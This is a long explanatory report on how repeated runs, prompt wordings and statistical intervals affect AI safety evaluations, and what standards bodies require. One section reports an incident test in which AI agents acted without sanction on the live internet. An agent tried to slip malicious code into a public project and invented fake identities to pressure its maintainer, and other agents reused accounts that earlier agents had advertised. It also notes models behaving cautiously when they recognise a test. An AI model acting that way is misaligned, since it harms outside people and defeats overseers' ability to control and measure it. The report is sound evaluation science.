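Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the wordings share, and finding such a mistake takes human labels. Weng and colleagues used labeled examples to choose one wording and adjust its scores. This beat a similarly adjusted average on new examples from the same benchmark, but on the other benchmark the adjusted average did better for six of the seven models. A judge prompt chosen with human labels for one kind of request may therefore not be the best for another.

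### Choosing and reporting the wordings

An evaluator first has to decide whose prompts the test should represent. If a company's software always sends the model the same template, testing that template is enough, and sensitivity to other wordings hardly matters. If members of the public type their own requests, the test needs wordings like theirs. Typos can represent people typing in a hurry, translations can represent speakers of other languages, sentences that mix languages can represent bilingual users, and deliberately disguised requests can represent attackers.

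In Zhou and colleagues' study, one wording revealed on average 53% of the unsafe requests that all five revealed together, and three revealed 85%. The researchers warn that their wordings are not a sample from any defined population, so the figures describe only that set. Three of the four rewordings also relied on the same Chinese translation software. A team that wants to know how Spanish-speaking teenagers would phrase a request should ask some of them to write it in their own words, because these wordings can't show that.

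A test of several wordings could then go as follows:

1. State which users the wordings stand for, and collect a pool of prompts that those users have written or might write.
2. Have people check that each prompt still asks for the same thing, before anyone sees the model's answers.
3. Draw the test prompts from the pool at random and publish them.
4. Rerun one wording several times to measure the noise floor.
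5. Report the average, the spread, the worst wording and the number of wordings.

The random draw matters because an evaluator who picks one prompt by hand can unintentionally get an unusual score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) gives examples for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. The published score was near the bottom of the range that other prompts produced for some models and near the top for others.

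A report should state how many wordings a test used, because the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of wordings. A model with a 5-point gap over 20 wordings is probably steadier than one with a 5-point gap over three.

The evaluator should also report how many requests changed label between wordings, because the average does not always show this. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in ten wordings each and complies 50 times out of 1,000. It might comply with the same five requests in every wording, or with 50 different requests in one wording each. The average compliance rate is 5% either way, but a user who tries all ten wordings would succeed with five requests in the first case and 50 in the second.

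## What repeated runs can certify

When a model refuses a prompt on one run and answers it on the next, an evaluator can't certify a single output, but she can certify a refusal rate. She estimates the rate from repeated runs and calculates how far off the estimate might be. Instead of claiming that "the model refuses this prompt", she might then claim that "the model refuses this prompt at least 95% of the time".

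### Ten attempts at a network attack

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

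Statisticians use the exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, to work out which success rates fit such a result. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>

The lower end of the interval, about 7%, is the value of p at which three or more successes in ten would happen 2.5% of the time. The upper end, about 65%, is the value at which three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. Over many tests, intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

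AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a later version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result runs from 26% to 88%. The success rate appears to have doubled, but if both versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two counts). An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

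The two counts for The Last Ones would not have been enough by themselves to show that the later version was stronger, but AISI had other evidence. The later version completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it.

Wide intervals can still support firm conclusions. A single confirmed success shows that the model can complete the attack. Even if the true success rate were 7%, the bottom of April's interval, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

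### What a clean record shows

Safety claims often rest on tests in which nothing went wrong. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For large n this is close to 3/n.

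| Clean runs | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures this allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies this bound to a test in which an evaluation procedure should have raised no alarms. The procedure raised none for 20 components, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 13.9%. This was below the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance, so they counted the test as passed. They also split the same components by operating regime, which gave 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%, but treated that figure as descriptive. The bound fell only because the same data were counted in smaller units.

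The same question applies to the zeros that AI companies publish, several of which *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, treating a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Google's Gemini report used the same kind of rule with 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula, which requires independent runs of the same kind. A bare "0%" is worse, because it could mean 0 of 10, 0 of 10,000 or a small rate rounded down.

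Certifying a low failure rate takes many more test episodes if one of them fails. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot's failure rate is below 5%. It takes 45 episodes with no failures and 77 with one.

These bounds hold only if the evaluator decides the number of runs in advance. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time, and its developer tests it in rounds of 59 runs, enough that a round with no failures would appear to show a rate below 5%. Each round has roughly a 5% chance of having no failures. A developer who ran up to 20 rounds, planning to publish the first with no failures, would have a 63% chance of getting one.

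*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of encountering a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The bound falls as testing continues and stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The method assumes that testers draw every input independently from one fixed distribution. A red team would violate this assumption by following up its most promising attacks.

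### More runs or more tasks

Most evaluations report an average over many tasks, and this average has two sources of uncertainty. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, separate them with a formula. Suppose the evaluator draws m tasks from a large population of similar tasks and runs each k times. If task i has success probability p<sub>i</sub>, the variance of the average score is

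Var(score) = Var(p<sub>i</sub>)/m + E[p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)]/(mk)

E is the average over the population of tasks. The first term comes from the choice of tasks, since another sample might have been easier or harder. The second comes from chance within each run. Only the second term contains k, so reruns can shrink it but not the first.

The table shows the effect on three imaginary tests of 100 tasks, each with a score of 50%. The figures are standard errors (the square root of the variance) in percentage points.

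| Kind of test | 1 run per task | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks always pass, half always fail | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Every task is a coin flip | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0 |

The three tests look the same with one run per task, but a second run distinguishes them. Every result repeats if each task always passes or always fails, whereas about half the results change if each task has a 50% chance of passing. The system with repeatable results is also easier to rely on, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

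The first term matters only if the claim extends beyond the tested tasks. If a company's agent will only ever do those 100 jobs, the evaluator can ignore the choice of tasks and estimate the average as precisely as needed by adding reruns. But a claim about hacking ability in general depends on which hacking tasks the evaluator had.

On real benchmarks both terms are large. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% with the R2E-Gym scaffold, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that the standard deviation of its score between runs was 1.5 points. With 500 tasks, the formula gives a total standard error of about 2.1 points for a single run. About half of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, so even unlimited reruns would leave a standard error of about 1.5 points in any estimate of the agent's performance on similar software problems.

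*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measures this limit for several models on a code benchmark. Differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, so unlimited reruns would narrow the margin of error by only 3% to 23%. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 answers to every question in their benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 answers per question instead of one cut the standard error from 1.65 to 1.00 points on a 756-question reasoning test, but only from 0.45 to 0.39 on a test with 12,187 questions.

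For a fixed number of runs, an evaluator gets the most precise average by using as many different tasks as possible and running each once. Reruns are useful when good tasks are scarce, as in advanced hacking tests, or when the claim is about a particular task, such as one dangerous request. They also show which tasks give different results from run to run, which can't be seen from an average.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that adding runs or tasks will not average out the effects of temperature and scoring method. An evaluator can only repeat the test under other settings and report how much the score changes.

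### Runs that are not separate observations

Repeating a deterministic run adds no information. If a server returns the same refusal, bit for bit, 3,000 times, the evaluator still has one observation, so she can't use 3,000 as the sample size in the zero-failure formula. On the 756-question test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% at temperature zero and averaged 29.0% under sampling. Repeating the temperature-zero test would have given 24.8% each time, so it could not have revealed the sampling average.

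Runs can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that the best and worst of 50 runs of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems should differ by about 3 points, but in their data they differed by 18.6. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the expected gap was just over 2 points and the actual gap was 2.3. Something the formula does not allow for, perhaps a software fault, probably affected an entire run of the Llama model. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the 18.6-point gap.

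*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a milder case. Over 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation could be at most 4.7 points at the runs' average score. The difference is too small to prove that the tasks in a run were linked, but a link is plausible because the judge wrote a new list of things to look for each time.

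By contrast, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) concludes that rerun noise is a minor factor, because differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variance in its results. That conclusion seems too strong. Chance variation on individual questions would not appear as a difference between whole runs, and would probably fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis left unexplained. The 1% figure is therefore better evidence that the runs were independent than that their results were stable.

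### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but he refused.

The exact interval for 10 out of 122 is 4% to 15%, but it would be a mistake to read that as the chance that an AI agent misbehaves. The runs covered seven models. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves these counts:

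| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 0.1–15% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | – |

The other five models averaged about nine runs each. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, so zero failures is weak evidence about any one model's reliability.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. So a first transgression made others more likely. If most of the nine Mythos 5 runs resulted from one, the evidence is closer to a single event than to nine. The interval of 10% to 36% would then be too narrow, and working out by how much would require tracing which runs influenced which.

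The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and left internet access open, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. The report is strong evidence that these agents can behave this way, but it gives little indication of how often they would.

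A mismatch with real use can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. The simulated networks in The Last Ones have no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. More attempts on the same simulated network would not settle that question.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

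A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 10 failures in 10,000 uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate in this way and shows that the result depends on what counts as a failure. Of the models it tested, Gemma produced almost no incoherent text but gave answers other than refusals 14% of the time, while GPT-OSS produced incoherent text 6% of the time. Which of the two fails more often can depend on whether incoherent text counts as a failure.

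Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers the software that flies aircraft, which may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

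They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose that each version handles one input per second and fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions will rarely fail together, and the whole system will fail about once in 100 million hours. But if the failures are linked, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. The only way to rule that out is to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

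AI developers who combine safeguards run the same risk. If a model fails to refuse 1% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 1%, the share that gets past both could be higher than the 1 in 10,000 they would get by multiplying the two rates, because a request unusual enough to get past one may well get past the other.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged limits on what anyone can show about software that needs ultra-high dependability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

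Even a clean test record can leave a substantial chance of failure in later use. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, then after n clean runs the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over half. An evaluator with 3,000 clean runs and no other evidence should therefore give roughly even odds that the next 3,000 uses will be free of failures.

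Part of Butler and Finelli's argument doesn't apply to language models, because a test of a chatbot doesn't have to run in real time. Three million clean runs of 1,000 tokens each would support a failure rate below one in a million and use 3 billion tokens, while Bjarnason and colleagues used more than 25 billion on their coding experiment. Long agent tasks can use far more tokens per run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, so 3,000 clean attempts could use 300 billion tokens and would support only a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

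*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves this limit formally. For any scoring rule and any maximum test size, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter scoring rule counts more outputs as harmful, which raises the harm rate and can make it detectable again. The theorem assumes roughly independent runs, but dependence can make clean results even weaker evidence. For example, if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves cautiously throughout, the additional results all reflect that same response to being tested.

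### Estimating rare failures from small tests

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. The researchers alter a model's internal values to make an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

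Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 5 under the unsafe version. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives that answer about 100 times, and each counts as 0.0005 of a failure. Dividing the total of 0.05 by 500 gives the original probability of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers. The researchers report estimates of about this size from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it can underestimate the risk if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely produces.

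That method estimates the risk of one prompt at a time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst prompt among many that nobody has tested yet. They work as follows:

1. Collect a set of test prompts, say 1,000, and estimate for each the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. This is the prompt's elicitation probability, and it can be tiny without being zero.
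2. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line continues, −ln p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A test could therefore point to a serious risk even if no prompt in it ever produced the harmful answer.

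The test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method's predictions of the highest elicitation probability came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

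The forecasts depend on strong assumptions. Deployment prompts must come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which rules out attackers who learn from each failure. The straight line must continue far beyond the data, and it is fitted to only ten points, so another set of test prompts could change its slope. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which they could calculate with little compute, rather than the probability that the model would give any useful instructions. A forecast of high risk is a good reason to investigate, but a forecast of low risk doesn't carry the guarantee of an exact interval.

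### When a second evaluator has reproduced a rate

Two evaluators who test the same varying system should not expect identical outputs or exactly the same score. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) shows that a rerun can fail to reproduce the same outputs even when the rate of agreement is stable. The researchers sent the same 100 requests to a judge model twice, a day apart, and required 99% of its rankings to match, but only 78 did. When they compared many test sessions, rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days, a difference well below the 3 points they had decided beforehand to treat as noise.

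Evaluators need a rule for deciding when two rates agree, and the obvious ones work badly. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is too lenient for small tests, because their intervals are wide. The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap widely, but they could do so even if one system's true rate were twice the other's. Checking whether the second rate falls inside the first evaluator's 95% interval is too strict, because a perfect repeat of the same size would fail about one time in six.

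A better rule starts from the decision that the result has to support:

1. The evaluators agree on the model version, the settings, the scoring rule and the tasks, or the population from which they will draw tasks.
2. Before the second test, they set a tolerance, which is the largest difference in rates that would not change the decision.
3. The second evaluator fixes her number of runs, carries out the test, and calculates a 95% interval for the difference between the two rates.
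4. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, she has reproduced the result. If the whole interval lies outside it, she has contradicted the result. Otherwise the tests were too small to tell.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 points, the first evaluator measures a rate of 30%, and the second measures 33%. With 100 independent runs each, the interval for the difference is −10 to +16 points, which is inconclusive because it extends beyond the tolerance. With 400 runs each, the interval is −3 to +9 points, which is within the tolerance, so the second evaluator has reproduced the result.

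The tolerance is a judgement that evaluators have to defend. *MoveBench* (2026), which tests models as sports and health coaches, counts two scores as agreeing if they differ by at most 0.2, and describes this as a choice for the study, not a validated threshold. A safety test should use a smaller tolerance when the result is close to a limit that matters, such as a company's threshold for releasing a model.

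Evaluators also need new runs to test how closely averages agree. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that a safety score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while a nine-run average was typically 0.9 points away. It concludes that ten runs are enough to compare models. But the nine runs were among those ten, so their average was bound to be close to the ten-run average. If single runs vary that much, the averages of two separate sets of ten would typically differ by about 4 points. Ten runs would therefore be enough to detect a 20-point difference between models but may not be enough to detect a 5-point one.

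A second evaluator checking a claim that failures are rare has to reproduce an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the first evaluator sees no failures in 300 runs and claims a rate below 1%. The second also does 300 runs and sees one failure. Her data are consistent with a rate of up to 1.6%, so they neither establish nor contradict the claim. If both evaluators tested the same system in the same way, they can combine their results. One failure in 600 runs gives an upper limit of 0.8%, which still supports the claim of a rate below 1%. The failure would disprove a claim that the system never fails.

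When the result is a ranking, evaluators should check the order as well as the scores. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared eight model variants and repeatedly redrew the test prompts at random from the original set. The worst model kept its place in 99% of the redrawn tests, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. A second evaluator with new prompts would probably find the same worst model, but would have a fair chance of ranking a different model first.

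## What safety cases, standards and regulators accept as repeatable evidence

Few rules for AI evaluations specify a number of runs. Regulators and standards bodies ask evaluators to repeat their tests, keep records and report uncertainty, but they usually let the evaluator decide how much is enough. None of the main documents on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) requires identical outputs across runs, though some older fields have come closer to requiring them.

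### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing it is optional, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance by other methods. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

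The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour". Results must be accurate within the test (internal validity), informative about behaviour outside it (external validity) and reproducible, which the chapter defines as getting consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. Metrologists would call this repeatability, except that other people may do the repeating. Requiring only "consistent" results allows for a model whose answers vary, but the definition sets no limit on how much two results may differ.

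The Code lists several ways to show reproducibility. An independent team can reproduce the result, the developer can give the EU's AI Office its test data, code and methods, or the developer can use public interfaces, standards and tools. The list joins these options with "and/or", so a developer could use only the last, which is the weakest. Testing through a public interface lets outsiders send the same prompts, but it doesn't show that they would get similar results.

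The Code lists reruns under internal validity, as one example of good practice alongside large samples and tests of statistical significance. Its commitments on resources and records are firmer. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for reruns, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Companies must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. These provisions don't mention random seeds.

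Run-to-run variation could also affect which models get an outside evaluation. Under the Code, a developer can skip that evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Suppose the new model is really 3 points better, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues measured for one coding agent. With one run each, the new model has about an 8% chance of scoring no higher than the old one. If scores are averaged over ten runs each, that chance is almost zero. The Code tells developers to allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors, and they can't choose a sensible margin without repeated runs.

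### Guidance from NIST and the International Network

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 lists the number of trials per question among the settings an evaluator chooses. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats this number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment, from Rabanser's group, calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement because accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time or different ones.

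The paper's five runs per task are enough to reveal large inconsistencies but not small ones. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will still pass all five runs 59% of the time. The paper also recommends that evaluators state whether a person will check the system's work, because 90% accuracy may be acceptable for an assistant but inadequate for a system that acts alone.

NIST followed in February with AI 800-3, a report on statistical methods. Its summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, names the two kinds of claim distinguished in the last section. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on only the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is accuracy across the larger population of similar questions.

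Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and would give the same answers on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%. The usual formula treats the questions as a random sample and gives a margin of about 7 points either way, which suits generalized accuracy but is far too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST therefore asks evaluators to state which quantity they are estimating and what they have assumed.

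The report also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It usually gave narrower margins of error than simple averages but required more assumptions, and it separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. An assessor who saw only these averages would have missed that the models were more consistent on each question in the table task, and that their scores varied more between questions there, than in the logic task.

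A further draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, followed on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI system's help.

The most detailed advice on reruns is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators. The Network has ten members, including the EU, the US, the UK and Japan, and used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It advises evaluators to:

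- run each question several times, and document the number of runs
- document and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and expect some variation even at temperature zero
- record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all relevant settings
- keep full logs of the model's answers and of the judge's verdicts
- report standard errors or intervals with the results

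Seeds are not on the Network's list, and several commercial services no longer accept them.

The Network also advises evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model to do so on 70% to 80% of the questions and keep the rest for the final test, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions they report. This makes results less precise. A 200-question benchmark would leave about 50 questions for the final test. If the model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for all 200. If the claim extends to similar questions, more runs per question would recover only part of the lost precision. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that very large benchmarks need a smaller tuning share.

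The guide doesn't cover refusal tests or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It leaves agents to other documents, although the Network thinks many of the same practices apply to them. Larsen's unstable copyright requests and AISI's simulated network attacks therefore fall outside its scope.

### When a repeat counts as a success

Social scientists who use language models to label texts have proposed a test for replication. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), a replication succeeds if its results fall within margins that researchers set in advance, for instance two standard deviations of the original average. Similar limits apply to the spread of the results and to disagreement about individual items. Under the guideline, researchers should run each task several times, with more runs where they see more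 uncertainty, and report the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, software and date of access.

A margin based on the standard deviation makes noisy results easier to replicate. Suppose two studies each report an average accuracy of 70%, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 points. A repeat that scores 62% would replicate only the second. The decision-based tolerance described in the last section avoids this problem.

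*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) uses the term "replication" more strictly. The study tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program a language model builds from it. The researchers released all the model's responses, so anyone can repeat the analysis and get exactly the same numbers. They call collecting new responses "a new sample, not a replication", whereas the social scientists would call it a replication if the results fell within the margins.

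The same study shows how to prove that nobody picked a lucky random draw. The researchers used 16 random bits to assign the formats, which allows 65,536 possible assignments. They sealed their plan and named a future number from NIST's Randomness Beacon, a public service that publishes random numbers. The assignment follows from the sealed plan and the number published on 7 August 2026, so anyone can recompute it, and the researchers couldn't have known it when they wrote the plan. An evaluator could choose sampling seeds the same way, which would address the worry that a developer might try 20 seeds and submit the best run.

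| Document | Repeated runs | Records | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | An example of good practice | Description of evaluations and results, kept for ten years | Significance and statistical power, as examples |
| AI 800-2 draft, as described by Princeton University | A setting the evaluator chooses | Settings; releasing transcripts is an emerging practice | Statistical analysis of results |
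| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Several per question | Full logs, versions and settings | Standard errors or intervals |
| *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* | As many as the uncertainty requires | Version, prompt, settings, software, date | Variation across runs |

### Safety cases for a missing ability

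A safety case can have the right structure and still rest on very few runs, because dividing it into claims, arguments and evidence doesn't specify how much testing is enough. This matters most for inability arguments, which conclude that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. The hacking template described earlier is one of these.

To claim that an attacker who tries 100 times has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a developer would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%. With no other evidence, supporting that at 95% confidence would take about 5,800 independent attempts, all of them failures. By comparison, AISI made ten attempts per model version at its hardest simulated attacks.

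Developers therefore need other evidence for such a claim, and partial progress is probably the most useful kind. Ten failed runs are fairly convincing evidence that a model can't complete a 32-step attack if it stops at step 5 every time for the same reason, but weak evidence if it sometimes reaches step 30. Ulurmak and Kurban also want safety evaluations to fix the number of attempts in advance and to track locked versions of a model over time. With a fixed number, the assessor at least knows what kind of attacker the claim covers.

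A change to the model can undermine even a well-supported safety case. Lee and colleagues note that many companies build on a language model that another firm maintains and may update without their control. Those companies can't freeze the system they have certified.

### Laboratories, medical software and aircraft

Testing laboratories have long worked with results that vary. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard that accreditation bodies use to assess them, requires a laboratory to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and to keep records good enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. An AI evaluator could adopt both rules without waiting for models to become repeatable.

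Medical regulators began with a stricter idea of repeatability. A 2019 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper on AI-based medical software described an algorithm as "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and doesn't change with use. It contrasted these with adaptive algorithms, which keep learning after release.

A generative model fits neither description well. If its weights are frozen but it samples its answers, it doesn't change with use but can give different results for the same input. If a company serves it with exact replay but replaces it every month, its results repeat only until the next update. The FDA's definition combines repeatability and stability over time, and an assessor of a language model needs to ask about them separately.

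The FDA has since become more flexible about changes. Its December 2024 guidance lets manufacturers describe planned updates in advance, along with how they will test them. The agency also convened an advisory committee on generative AI devices in November 2024. Advance plans cover deliberate changes, but they don't establish how much variation between runs is acceptable.

Aviation engineers have considered whether the neural network on an aircraft's computer must behave exactly like the one its developers trained. Engineers often convert a trained network to a coarser number format to fit the onboard hardware. If the converted network replicates the original exactly, tests of the original still apply. If the match is only approximate, the engineers have to show that the differences stay within a tolerance. An AI company that evaluates its model in a deterministic mode and then serves customers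 with faster kernels is also deploying only an approximate replica of what it tested.

### What evaluators report in practice

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, a report that includes evaluation results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators say the field has no agreed rules about what these reports should contain, and the reports can give few details of how a company got its results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, says transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

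Some companies publish the number of attempts, but they count successes differently, as their published zeros showed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the EU Code and mentions pass@5 results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A pass@5 figure is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a company reports that a model solved half of the dangerous tasks in a test at least once in five runs. The model might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it might solve each task on about 13% of runs. An attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at half the tasks in the first case and at practically all of them in the second. Readers could distinguish the two cases if the company published the number of successful runs for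 each task.

AISI's reports on its simulated attacks and on the live-internet incident are more useful because they state both the number of runs and the number with a given result. Readers can calculate intervals from these counts, but not from a percentage alone.

Outside evaluators may also have too little time for reruns. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on working conditions and conflicts of interest. In its AEF-1 disclosure, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, reported that it got four of the five business days OpenAI had agreed to give it with GPT-6 Astra before release, and that it reduced the scope of its tests. According to the disclosure, AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days as often necessary, which matches the example in the EU Code. An evaluator with four days has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating the ones it has.

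In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that it signalled no government regulation for now. An auditor would still need enough time and access to repeat the tests.

### Whether safety-critical systems should be deterministic

All of this guidance allows outputs to vary. A stricter position is that nobody should use an AI system where lives depend on it unless it gives the same output for the same input.

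Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases relied on components that gave the same outputs for the same inputs, so a test result stayed valid until someone changed the design. After an accident, investigators could feed the recorded inputs into the system and watch it fail again. Exact replay would give engineers these benefits for AI models, and the slowdown it causes is shrinking. The latest software slows a model by only a few percent in some tests.

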